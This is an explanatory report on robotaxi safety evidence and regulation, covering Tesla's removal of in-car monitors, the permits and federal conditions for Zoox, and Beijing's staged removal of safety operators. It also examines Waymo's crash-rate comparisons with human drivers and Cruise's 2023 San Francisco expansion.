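Miles driven with a monitor in the passenger seat are slightly better evidence of how the car would do alone than miles driven with a safety driver, who can correct a small steering mistake almost without noticing. With the driver's seat empty, the software has to recover by itself, which puts everyone nearby at higher risk. The monitor's interventions still leave the same gap in the evidence as a safety driver's takeovers, and Tesla hasn't published how often its monitors intervened.

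### Taking the monitors out

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, announced in January 2026 that some Austin cars were carrying riders with no monitor on board. Observers filmed other Teslas following some of these cars. An employee in a chase car can see a mistake from behind and perhaps call for a stop, but has even less control than a monitor in the passenger seat.

The rest of the Austin fleet took about seven months to catch up. In August, IT之家 relayed data suggesting that the whole Austin service was running without monitors. The data had been given to The Verge by Ethan McKanna, a hobbyist who runs a website tracking Tesla's robotaxis. Tesla doesn't publish which cars have a monitor, so the public had to rely on his records.

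Tesla also expanded more slowly than it had planned. In its shareholder report for the last quarter of 2025, it scheduled launches in Phoenix, Las Vegas, Miami, Orlando and Tampa for the first half of 2026, according to IT之家. By early November, its service without monitors still covered only cities in Texas and Florida.

Driverless mileage still grew quickly. Tesla announced on September 3 that its cars had passed one million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). More than three-fifths of those miles were driven in about six weeks, which left little time for rare problems to show up in the newer cities.

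On an earnings call in the spring, Tesla's executives said that the unsupervised cars in Texas had not had any crashes or injuries. That is encouraging but weak evidence. Even if the cars had driven 380,000 miles without an injury crash, the rule of three would put the upper bound on their injury-crash rate at about 8 per million miles, roughly twice the human rate in the cities that Waymo studied. A million miles without an injury crash would lower that bound to 3, slightly below the human rate, but a mileage total doesn't show whether anyone was hurt.

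### Permits in Nevada and California

Tesla asked Nevada for permission to run up to 5,000 robotaxis around Las Vegas. On August 19, 2026, *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10* (Popa, 2026) reported that the regulator had allowed ten cars, capped their speed at 45 mph and barred airport pickups. The next day, the Nevada Transportation Authority's commissioners approved Tesla for 5,000 cars in its first 12 months. The ten-car limit presumably came from a temporary permit.

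Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026) lists the conditions Tesla has to meet. It must supply inspection documents, insurance and its fares before it can start, and it needs approval for any change to its operational design domain. Tesla also needs separate permission from the county to operate at the airport.

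Nevada, unlike California, limits the size of a fleet. At the same meeting, it limited Tesla to 5,000 cars and Waymo to 1,000, although Waymo had driven several hundred times as many driverless miles. The limits evidently don't correspond to the companies' safety records. A limit of 5,000 also does little to restrain Tesla, whose whole service was still small.

In California, where Tesla still relies on its charter permit, an employee sits in the driver's seat. To remove that driver, Tesla would have to start obtaining the state's driverless permits.

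### What Tesla's crash reports leave out

By mid-January 2026, Tesla had reported 14 crashes of its Austin robotaxis to NHTSA, all from the period when the cars carried monitors. The federal form records details such as the date, the speed and what the car hit, and includes a description of the crash. Waymo and Zoox make those descriptions public, but for most of its first year, Tesla asked NHTSA to keep its descriptions confidential.

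The description often matters more than the rest of the form. If a robotaxi was stationary when another car hit it, the other driver may have been texting, or the robotaxi may have stopped for no reason in a lane of moving traffic. Without the description, an outsider can count the crashes but can't sort them by cause.

When the descriptions became public in May 2026, two described crashes in which remote staff were driving the car at low speed, a detail nobody could have learned from the redacted forms. One car hit a fence and the other a construction barrier. Neither crash was serious, but both show that a remote driver can cause a crash as well as rescue a car.

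Remote driving matters more for the Cybercab, a two-seat car that Tesla began producing in April 2026, because it has no steering wheel or pedals. An employee can climb into a stuck Model Y and drive it away. According to a summary of a CNBC report in AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*, Musk told shareholders in December that Cybercabs get stuck and that staff then drive them remotely.

In July, Tesla had not yet explained how it would get the Cybercab through federal rules written for cars with human controls. In October, a Cybercab lost a door panel in a crash in Philadelphia, where Tesla had no permit to run robotaxis. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab loses its entire door panel in a Philadelphia crash*, could not establish who was at fault.

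### Zoox's two fleets

Zoox's robotaxi is box-shaped, with two pairs of seats facing each other. It has no steering wheel for a safety driver to use, so Zoox can't put it through ordinary supervised testing.

The company gets around this with a separate test fleet. It has driven Toyota Highlanders fitted with its automated driving system in Las Vegas since 2019, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal. Employees use the test cars to map a city and find local problems before the robotaxi arrives. In Los Angeles, the test fleet started in spring 2025 and the robotaxi in November 2026.

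When Waymo removes the safety driver, it keeps using the same car on the same streets. When Zoox does so, it also switches from Highlanders to its robotaxi. What the software has learned about cyclists and traffic lights should carry over, but the robotaxi has a different shape and weight, and it brakes and steers differently. The Highlanders' record is therefore good evidence of how well the software interprets a street, but weaker evidence of how the robotaxi will behave in an emergency.

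Zoox still follows most of the usual steps with passengers. *Federal regulators give Zoox an exemption for its custom-built robotaxis* describes how the company began driving the robotaxi on public roads near its California headquarters in early 2023, then carried employees, and then their friends and families. Zoox next admitted early public riders, whom it calls Explorers. Hall (2026) reports in *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica* that the company is following the same order in Los Angeles, where only employees, their families and friends can ride so far. Zoox plans to open a waiting list there in 2027.

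### From free rides to fares

Federal safety standards are written for cars with a driver, who needs mirrors, wipers and a brake pedal. Zoox at first certified that its robotaxi met those standards anyway. It later told NHTSA that it had certified the vehicle in good faith, but acknowledged that the agency read the rules differently.

NHTSA settled the matter on August 4, 2025, by letting Zoox run the vehicles as a demonstration. In its letter, NHTSA (2025) attached 28 conditions, which amount to an unusually detailed federal gate:

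- Zoox could not keep any fares.
- It could use only roads with posted limits of up to 25 mph in San Francisco, 40 mph in Foster City and 45 mph around Las Vegas.
- It could not drive in heavy rain, snow, thick fog or winds above 25 mph.
- A trained remote assistant had to be attentive at all times and ready to make any of the vehicles stop or pull over.
- Staff had to be available to go to a stuck vehicle and move it.

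The letter also capped the fleet at 50 vehicles. To exceed that number, Zoox had to submit a full month of reports, supply certain measurements from its driving in August, and meet with NHTSA to discuss them. The details of those measurements are redacted in the public copy of the letter, and the visible conditions include no threshold that Zoox had to meet.

The monthly reports had to list every unplanned response from a remote assistant, every attempt to reach a minimal risk condition, every loss of connection longer than 15 seconds and every very hard stop. They also had to give each vehicle's mileage, so NHTSA could work out how often Zoox's cars needed human help. All seven companies had refused to give Senator Markey that rate, and the letter doesn't require anyone to publish it.

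In June 2025, the Nevada Transportation Authority (2025) gave Zoox a temporary permit to offer free rides in at most 65 vehicles.

Zoox needed a commercial exemption to charge passengers. NHTSA invited public comments in March 2026 and later granted the exemption, which runs from July 31, 2026, to July 31, 2028. It covers parts of eight standards and allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Zoox must publish maps of where the vehicles operate, keep all its remote operators in the United States, and report crashes and improper stops, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026).

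NHTSA found that the robotaxi was at least as safe overall as a car that meets the standards. That finding covers the equipment much more than how well the software drives. The agency regulates the driving through "Operational Authorizations", which, according to its notice, it can widen as the technology matures. It can also withdraw the exemption.

The annual limit is far above what Zoox can currently use. Shortly before the exemption, Zoox recalled all 105 of its vehicles because they might fail to detect heavy smoke, particularly at the scene of an emergency. Because the fleet was small, Zoox could fix the fault before thousands of vehicles had it.

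Zoox began charging in Las Vegas on August 10, 2026. By then its robotaxis had driven more than 3 million miles and carried a million riders across four cities, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox to Levy Fares, in US First for Controls-Free Taxis* (2026). Zoox added trips between the Las Vegas airport and the Strip in September.

Zoox's San Francisco rides were still free that month. The company needed deployment permits from both California agencies before it could charge there, as Tolomia (2026) noted in *Amazon's Zoox wins federal clearance to deploy paid robotaxis without steering wheels*. NHTSA is rewriting the standards that assume a human driver, and expects that later companies may then not need individual exemptions. The change would remove outdated rules about mirrors, but it would also remove the agency's easiest way of attaching conditions to a launch.

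### How Beijing empties the car seat by seat

American companies mostly choose their own order of steps for removing the driver, but in China city governments prescribe it. Beijing's rules for its trial zone in the southern suburb of Yizhuang require companies to move the employee, known as a safety operator, through four positions.

1. The driver's seat. The operator can steer and brake as usual. Beijing allowed companies to charge for such rides from November 2021.

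2. The front passenger seat. In April 2022, Baidu and Pony.ai became the first companies allowed to carry the public in Beijing this way, three years before Tesla did something similar in Austin.

3. The back seat. Testing with both front seats empty began in November 2022. The operator can help passengers and call for a stop but can do little else.

4. Outside the car. Testing with nobody on board began in December 2022 and public rides in March 2023. Beijing opened the way to fares that July.

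At each operator position, a company first tests without the public and then applies to carry passengers. Officials decide separately whether to let the company move the operator and whether to let it admit the public, so they can approve one without the other. Outsiders can easily check whether a company is following the sequence because they can see where the operator is sitting.

The operator's position shows how the car is supervised, though, not how well it drives. Pedestrians are affected most when the operator leaves the driver's seat, because nobody in the car can then steer around a pedestrian. Moving the operator from the front passenger seat to the back makes much less difference.

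The national mileage condition is too low to fill that gap. Under rules from 2021, before a company carries passengers in an area, it must complete at least 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres of automated driving there without a traffic violation or an at-fault crash. A thousand kilometres is about 620 miles, while California now requires 50,000 miles for each testing phase. By the rule of three, driving 620 miles without an at-fault crash rules out only cars that would cause a crash more than once every 207 miles. Cities can add their own conditions, and any serious company drives much further.

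China is stricter about remote staff. In December 2023 its transport ministry issued guidelines that let fully driverless taxis operate with remote safety operators in city-designated areas, but call for at least one operator for every three cars. A fleet of 3,000 would need 1,000 operators on duty. Waymo had about 70 for a fleet of that size, though none of them watches a particular car. The Chinese ratio gives each operator a realistic chance of noticing trouble, but the cost would make a large service hard to run profitably.

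### The Chinese fleets and the Wuhan failure

Baidu's Apollo Go is the largest of the Chinese services. It provided 3.1 million driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025 and passed 250,000 a week that October, which put it in the same range as Waymo at the time. Pony.ai ended 2025 with more than 1,100 robotaxis and ran paid driverless services in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen. WeRide had about 1,000 robotaxis in early 2026. It has also removed the operators from some of its cars in Abu Dhabi, so its record there reflects a different regulator, climate and style of driving.

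On March 31, 2026, a system failure stopped around 100 Apollo Go cars on roads in Wuhan, some with passengers inside. Chinese authorities reportedly stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars afterwards, including to companies whose cars had not failed.

No one could have predicted this failure from staged tests like Beijing's. An operator in any seat can see whether one car copes without help, but a fault in a shared system can stop a hundred cars that have each passed every stage. Waymo had a similar problem three months earlier, during the San Francisco power cut, when its cars sent more requests than its remote staff could answer. To test for such failures, a regulator has to look at the fleet, its network and its staffing together, because the number of miles per car and the operator's position will not reveal them.

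### What an outsider can check

| | Tesla | Zoox | Chinese operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supervises | Unclear for months in Austin | Nobody on board; remote staff on duty | Position set by the permit |
| Driverless mileage | Occasional company totals | Company totals; monthly figures to NHTSA under the 2025 letter | Occasional company totals |
| Crashes | Federal reports, with descriptions withheld for most of the first year | Federal reports with descriptions | No comparable public national database |
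| Use of remote help | Not published | Reported to NHTSA under the 2025 letter, not published | Not published |

Zoox's arrangement gives a regulator the most information, because one agency, NHTSA, receives reports of incidents, requests for help and miles driven. The public sees only part of this data, so it must rely on NHTSA to check whether Zoox's cars needed less help after a year of driving.

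Tesla's riders can see whether a monitor is on board, and volunteers have compiled their sightings into a fairly good record of the rollout. The record is useful for counting cars and how many of them run without a monitor. But it doesn't show how often remote staff intervene or how many miles the cars drove in each city, so it can't be used to calculate a local crash rate.

In China, the permits show what officials have allowed. Pony.ai and WeRide publish their fleet sizes and revenue every quarter because their shares trade in the United States, but there are no public figures for comparing the crash rates of their Chinese fleets.

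## Crash rates once the driver is gone

Once a fleet has driven far enough without safety drivers, analysts can compare its crashes per mile with the rate for human drivers, instead of estimating what the cars would have done alone. So far, outsiders can do this properly only for Waymo, because the other companies publish little or no mileage data.

### Making the two records comparable

Robotaxi companies report minor crashes that most human drivers would not. Until June 2025, NHTSA's reporting order covered any physical contact, however slight, while police records usually leave out crashes below a damage threshold, which is $1,000 in California and Texas. Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers on a regularly updated Safety Impact page. In 41% of its reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, the impact changed each vehicle's speed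 by less than 1 mph. Counting these minor impacts in a comparison with police-reported human crashes would make Waymo look far worse than it is.

Waymo's analysts therefore focus on crashes that both sets of records capture fairly well: those with any reported injury, those that set off an airbag, and those that seriously injure or kill someone. They count a crash no matter who caused it or whether the injured person was in the Waymo. They exclude crashes in which the Waymo was legally parked or nothing touched it, because police data don't count such vehicles either.

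Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. US police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. With 3.2 trillion miles driven, that works out to 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo's rate counts each of its cars that crashes, so it should be compared with the 3.3 figure. Using 1.9 instead would make the fleet look more than 70% worse than it is.

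The human miles also have to come from similar roads. Waymo's analysts take state data for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates and exclude freeways. They then weight the human crash rate by how much Waymo drives in each small part of the city. If people crash six times per million miles downtown and twice per million in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown, they average three crashes per million miles. The benchmark for a robotaxi fleet that does three-quarters of its driving downtown should be five.

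NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes nationally to the police, though the share may differ from city to city. Waymo's analysts therefore divide human drivers' police-reported injury-crash rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, Waymo's latest injury-crash rate would still be 74% lower than the human rate, instead of 82% lower. The analysts don't correct the airbag and serious-injury rates, which probably understates Waymo's advantage slightly on those measures.

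Each level of severity needs its own crash rate because minor crashes far outnumber serious ones. If human drivers had 200 minor crashes and two serious ones over some distance, and a robotaxi fleet had 100 minor crashes and four serious ones over the same distance, the fleet would have about half as many crashes in total but twice as many serious ones.

### Waymo's results

The first large comparison covered 7.1 million driverless miles up to October 2023. It found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmark, according to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

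*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025. This peer-reviewed study was the first to draw statistical conclusions about airbag and serious-injury crashes, and Waymo's rates were significantly lower than the human benchmarks for both. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the rate of injury crashes was 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87 to 99%) and the rate of airbag crashes was 91% lower (76 to 98%).

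The study split the crashes into 11 types and found none in which Waymo was significantly worse than human drivers. That is reassuring, but some types had few crashes, so the study could have missed a modest weakness in them.

The latest figures cover 271.3 million miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The crash counts below are calculated from Waymo's published rates and differences. The 95% intervals use the Poisson distribution and treat the human rate as exact.

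| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 (0.23–0.37) | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 (0.002–0.03) | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |

The bottom row is based on only three crashes. Waymo classifies these from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time, so the count could rise. Two more crashes would cut the reduction from 95% to 91%.

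Waymo's injury-crash rate is similar across cities, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The human benchmark varies much more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. This is why Waymo's rate is 90% below the benchmark in San Francisco but only 65% below it in Los Angeles.

Waymo had 88 rear-end injury crashes, almost half its injury crashes, compared with an expected 169. It had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with an expected 404. A driverless car can avoid running a red light, but it has less influence over whether the driver behind hits it.

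The advantage has held steady as the fleet has grown. Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes after about 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported the same reduction after 220 million. But each total includes all the earlier miles, so a recent decline in safety might not show yet. The airbag figures allow a rough check. Waymo had 34 airbag crashes in its first 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. The next 200 million miles added about 46, or 0.23 per million, so the newer miles were safer unless the counting method changed.

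### A comparison from raw counts

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, handled the reporting problem differently. The researchers read companies' crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car hadn't been carrying expensive sensors and a company's name. The answer was yes or maybe for 22% of the 736 crashes. Of the crashes in that 22%, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars.

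Police in the same urban areas recorded 901,525 human drivers in crashes, leaving out freeways. The calculation goes as follows:

Waymo: 64 / 49.957 million miles = 1.28 per million miles

Human drivers: 901,525 / 221,992 million miles = 4.06 per million miles

Ratio: 1.28 / 4.06 = 0.32, so Waymo's rate is 68% lower

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 64, since the human count is enormous. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is:

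√(1/64 + 1/901,525) = 0.125

Dividing and multiplying the ratio by e^(1.96 × 0.125), which is 1.28, gives a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.40, or 60 to 75% fewer crashes.

Waymo did a larger share of its driving in Phoenix than the human drivers in this sample did, which could distort the comparison. Human drivers covering Waymo's miles in each city would have had about 192 crashes at that city's human rate. Waymo had 64, or 67% fewer, so the mix of cities barely affects the result.

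Deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report is subjective. But the researchers counted every "maybe" as a yes, and the crash reports mentioned police involvement in only 68% of the cases marked as a definite yes. If anything, they probably counted too many Waymo crashes.

The two methods disagree most about Austin, where the IIHS study puts Waymo's crash rate 3% above that of human drivers and Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes. But the IIHS figure is based on only two Waymo crashes. The gap in San Francisco is harder to dismiss. There the IIHS study found a rate 35% below that of human drivers, based on 25 Waymo crashes and with an interval of about 4 to 56%, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The outcomes and the benchmarks both differ. The IIHS study's benchmark is 1.28 injury crashes per million miles, the rate for human drivers across the whole urban area,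 including Oakland. Waymo's is 6.71 after a correction for unreported crashes. Even before that correction it is about 4.6, because it gives more weight to the dense streets where Waymo mostly drives.

Waymo's weighting is fairer in principle because it accounts for the traffic where its cars drive. But it changes the benchmark so much that the exact 90% figure deserves less confidence than the conclusion that Waymo's cars crash less.

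### Insurance claims and academic studies

The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on two studies of liability claims, which people make against the party they hold responsible. These claims complement crash rates, which ignore fault. Over 3.8 million miles, property-damage claims against Waymo were 76% less frequent than those against human drivers in the same postal areas, and there were no bodily-injury claims.

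The second study covered 25.3 million miles in four cities. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that property-damage claims were 88% lower and bodily-injury claims 92% lower.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids relying on Waymo's mileage by comparing the mix of crash types. If one type of crash falls by more than the total, its share of the remaining crashes shrinks. Waymo's figures fit this pattern, with intersection collisions making up about 39% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers and 8% of Waymo's. But the mix can't show the overall crash rate, because a fleet could crash twice as often in every category and keep the same shares.

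Chen and Shladover, in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), compared crash rates in San Francisco and found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often than Waymo's. They had data from only about one million driverless miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise, but the difference is still a good reason not to assume that the whole industry matches Waymo's record.

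Abdel-Aty and Ding found in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* that automated cars were less likely to crash in most matched situations, but more likely to at dawn or dusk and while turning. Waymo's results at intersections suggest that its current cars don't have the problem with turns, but its published comparison isn't broken down by time of day.

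### How far to trust the comparison

Waymo's employees wrote the main studies, chose the methods and supplied the mileage data. This is a serious conflict of interest, but the company publishes a list of the crashes, with their federal report numbers, and the miles driven in each area, so anyone can repeat the calculation. NHTSA can investigate if crashes are missing.

The IIHS study is the best outside check, but it isn't completely independent because it uses Waymo's mileage and two of its authors had worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for such studies. Still, only a very large error in the mileage could explain the result. Waymo's 183 injury crashes would match the human rate if it had driven about 49 million miles instead of 271 million.

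The human benchmark includes drunk, exhausted and distracted drivers, so a lower crash rate doesn't show that a Waymo drives as well as a sober, attentive person. Waymo replies that the comparison is meant to measure its cars' effect on today's roads, and that nobody knows how many miles impaired people drive. Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare the cars with either all drivers or only sober, attentive ones, but warn that a crash rate below that of human drivers doesn't by itself make a fleet safe.

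Waymo's injury crash rate stays below the human rate even after a fairly harsh adjustment. Suppose impaired and distracted drivers cause half of all injury crashes while driving hardly any of the miles. Removing them would cut the human rate from 3.77 to about 1.9, and Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower. A comparison with the best human drivers could turn out differently.

Waymo's cars are also newer than most. Modern cars have automatic emergency braking and protect their occupants better, so some of Waymo's advantage might come from the age of its cars. The second Swiss Re study therefore compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo still had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer bodily-injury claims, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference.

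Many Waymo cars carry nobody, which leaves fewer people to injure and inflates Waymo's advantage in injury crashes. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 cars were empty. Of the crashes with an empty Waymo, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% when someone was on board. But airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%.

Empty driving also makes it harder to judge the safety of a journey. If half of a fleet's miles are empty, a rate of 0.67 per mile driven becomes 1.35 per mile with a passenger. That would still be 64% below the human benchmark, but the difference shrinks as the share of empty miles grows.

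The comparison doesn't cover freeways. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough freeway miles for a separate comparison. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on freeways and interstates, so this is a large part of ordinary driving. Waymo had an excellent record on city streets even though its cars came off the freeways because of trouble in construction zones. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have also objected that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

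### Deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate death rate because it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. This is higher than the usual rate of deaths because it counts every driver in a fatal crash. At that rate, people driving Waymo's 271.3 million miles would be involved in about six fatal crashes.

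Waymos were involved in two fatal crashes in San Francisco and Tempe in 2025, presumably among the three crashes in Waymo's most serious category. If only those two were fatal, a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had about a 6% chance of two or fewer fatal crashes. If all three were fatal, the chance of three or fewer would be about 15%. The record is encouraging but could still be due to luck.

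Waymo also has indirect evidence. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put a simulated Waymo in place of one of the cars. It avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the cars would avoid many of the mistakes that kill people, but the simulations don't cover fatal crashes that only a robotaxi would cause.

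In January 2025, a speeding vehicle in San Francisco hit a line of cars waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo. The crash killed a dog and a passenger in another car. According to Shaban, a reporter at NBC Bay Area, it was the first fatal collision in the United States involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat, and nobody blamed the Waymo.

In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of an empty Waymo that, according to the company, had yielded to a pedestrian while turning right. Less than a second later, another vehicle hit the motorcyclist and drove away. Police searched for that driver (Boing Boing, 2025).

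A pedestrian died in a crash involving a Waymo in Dallas in August 2026, after the period that Waymo's latest figures cover. Police said a car struck the man and sent him into the Waymo, which was in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). The Waymo was empty and had slowed down beforehand, according to company and police information relayed by Alvarez (*Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, 2026).

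In all three cases, the early accounts blamed other drivers or gave no reason to blame the Waymo. But these accounts came from the police and Waymo soon after the crashes, and only Waymo explained why its car slowed in Tempe. Finding that a car was not at fault also doesn't settle whether a good driver could have prevented the death. Waymo includes such crashes in its rates regardless of fault, which avoids arguing over each one, and the human benchmark also includes drivers who were not at fault.

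### What a low crash rate leaves out

In March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) points out that delays like this rarely appear in the federal data, because companies report collisions. A patient's death from such a delay would not change the crash rate. San Francisco's fire department had complained about blocked crews years earlier.

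A TechCrunch investigation that month found at least six cases in which police officers or firefighters had to drive a Waymo out of the way, according to Machine Herald (2026). One happened during a wildfire evacuation on a highway. That is few for a fleet of thousands, but emergency crews may have only minutes to spare, and nobody publishes a comparable figure for human drivers.

Crash rates also mostly leave out the effects of stalled cars. A crash counts if someone drives into a stationary Waymo, but not if a driver swerves around it and hits a cyclist, because nothing touched the Waymo. Police data on human drivers leave out such crashes in the same way, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But robotaxis may stop in the road more often than people do, and the 1,593 long stops during San Francisco's power cut would add to Waymo's crash rate only if someone hit one of the cars.

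The average also gives no extra weight to behaviour that almost no human would show. In November 2025, a Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona, stopped on the foot of a teenage passenger who was getting out. It stayed there until emergency crews lifted the car, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. A passer-by heard the boy screaming for help, and a human driver would have heard him too and moved the car within seconds. The statistics count this as at most one injury crash, the same as a rear-end collision that leaves someone with a sore neck.

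Rare faults like this matter more as the fleet grows. A fault that injures someone once in 10 million miles would raise the injury rate from 0.67 to 0.77 per million, a small rise next to 3.77. But at the four million miles a week Waymo was driving in early 2026, it would injure someone about every two and a half weeks. Engineers could miss the fault if they watched only the average, but would probably recognise the pattern within a couple of months if they read the individual reports.

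Some crashes need an investigation even if the fleet's record is excellent. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries and didn't need to go to hospital. The NTSB opened an investigation into the cause. A careful driver slows down near a school because a child might run out, and Waymo's low rate of pedestrian injuries doesn't show whether its car had slowed enough that morning.

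## Cruise's expansion and the crash of October 2, 2023

Cruise started driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021, six months before Waymo began giving them to its employees there, and in June 2022 it became the first company to charge for them there. On October 2, 2023, one of its cars ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath.

### From night rides to all-day service

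The California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution TL-19137* (2022) let Cruise charge for driverless rides on selected San Francisco streets from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. Cruise had 70 robotaxis in the city by the end of that year, according to *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup to cautionary tale* (Mathews, 2024), which draws on interviews with 11 former employees and contract workers.

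They disagreed about whether the cars had been ready. One said Cruise had tested them thoroughly before the paid launch, with billions of simulated miles, trials on private roads and tens of thousands of miles with human drivers. This person also recalled the company shrinking or stopping the fleet over small problems. Another said staff had warned that the cars weren't ready, citing some that froze in the middle of intersections. Both may be right, since enough testing for a few cars at night may not be enough for hundreds in daytime traffic.

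An anonymous former insider told Mathews that in 2023 Cruise set itself a target of $150 million in annual revenue, and that its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, was making deployment decisions "on the fly at night". This is one person's account, and Vogt declined to comment. If it is accurate, Cruise had nothing like Waymo's Safety Board, which approves targets before it sees the results.

The pressure to grow also came from General Motors. In June 2023, its chief executive repeated a forecast that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030 (Insurance Journal, 2023). Cruise had obtained permits for driverless rides in Phoenix in September 2022, was pursuing a service in Austin, and was looking at Nashville, Japan and Dubai.

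In December 2022, Cruise asked the CPUC to let it charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco, at any hour and at up to 35 mph. It could already offer free driverless rides across the city, day and night, and paid rides with a safety driver. The application was therefore mainly about fares, but charging them would give Cruise a reason to put many more cars on the road.

### What the city reported

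San Francisco's transport agencies objected. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) summarises their evidence, which included 911 calls about 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars between May 29 and December 31, 2022. Most of the stops involved Cruise cars. The agencies also described cars that blocked buses and trams, ran over a fire hose or drove into emergency scenes.

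Complaints grew in 2023. By August, the fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, had counted at least 55 incidents that year involving Cruise and Waymo cars, according to Local News Matters. Axios' *San Francisco city officials want to halt robotaxi expansion* (2023) reported that the city's transport agency put the number of known incidents of all kinds since June 2022 at nearly 600. According to Cruise figures published by The Independent, staff had to recover cars that had malfunctioned or shut down 177 times between January and mid-July, including 26 times with a passenger inside. Waymo recorded 58 such recoveries over a similar period.

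These counts don't show which company's cars behaved worse per mile. They were also incomplete. Mission Local (2023) reported that the companies didn't disclose how often their cars got in the way of emergency crews, so the fire department relied on firefighters, transit operators and passers-by, who missed some incidents and reported others twice. Some of the increase must also have come from growth in the number of cars.

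But the firefighters' argument didn't depend on the exact total, because even a short delay can matter. The City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) notes that a fire can double in size in a minute. Nicholson told the CPUC that it wasn't her department's job to "babysit" the companies' vehicles.

The city wanted the CPUC to define measures of driverless readiness and publish each company's results for at least 30 days before allowing any expansion. It also wanted Cruise to keep its paid driverless cars out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, and to expand its fleet in fixed steps.

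Cruise replied that the city was trying to reopen policy questions the CPUC had settled, and that the DMV was responsible for judging how well the cars drove. It also said it had expanded gradually, starting with a small night-time service. That was true of its paid rides, but it didn't answer the question of what evidence should justify the next step.

### The vote of August 10

The CPUC approved Cruise's request, and a similar one from Waymo, by three votes to one (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares*, 2023). Both companies could now charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour, with no limit on the number of cars.

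The commission said its rules didn't prescribe an order of expansion or set thresholds for past performance. It called the city's reports of blocked streets concerning, but said they were anecdotes and not robust enough to change the outcome.

The commission also rejected the city's estimate that Cruise had more injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and it was right that the evidence was weak. The city had based its estimate on four crashes in about 790,000 miles, or 5.1 per million. With so few crashes, the 95% interval runs from about 1.4 to 13 per million. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 per million, so Cruise could have been much safer than human drivers or much more dangerous. Three of the four crashes happened with a safety driver on board, and in three of the four, another road user ran into the back of the Cruise car.

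But it was less demanding about evidence in Cruise's favour. It found that Cruise had a "good safety record", citing five collisions under the paid driverless permit, none with injuries. Those five collisions are as weak a basis for estimating the rate of serious ones as the city's four crashes were. The resolution's appendix also describes a June 2022 collision between a driverless Cruise car and a Toyota Prius, after which people in both vehicles received medical treatment. That trip may have fallen outside the paid permit, but it was still part of Cruise's driverless record.

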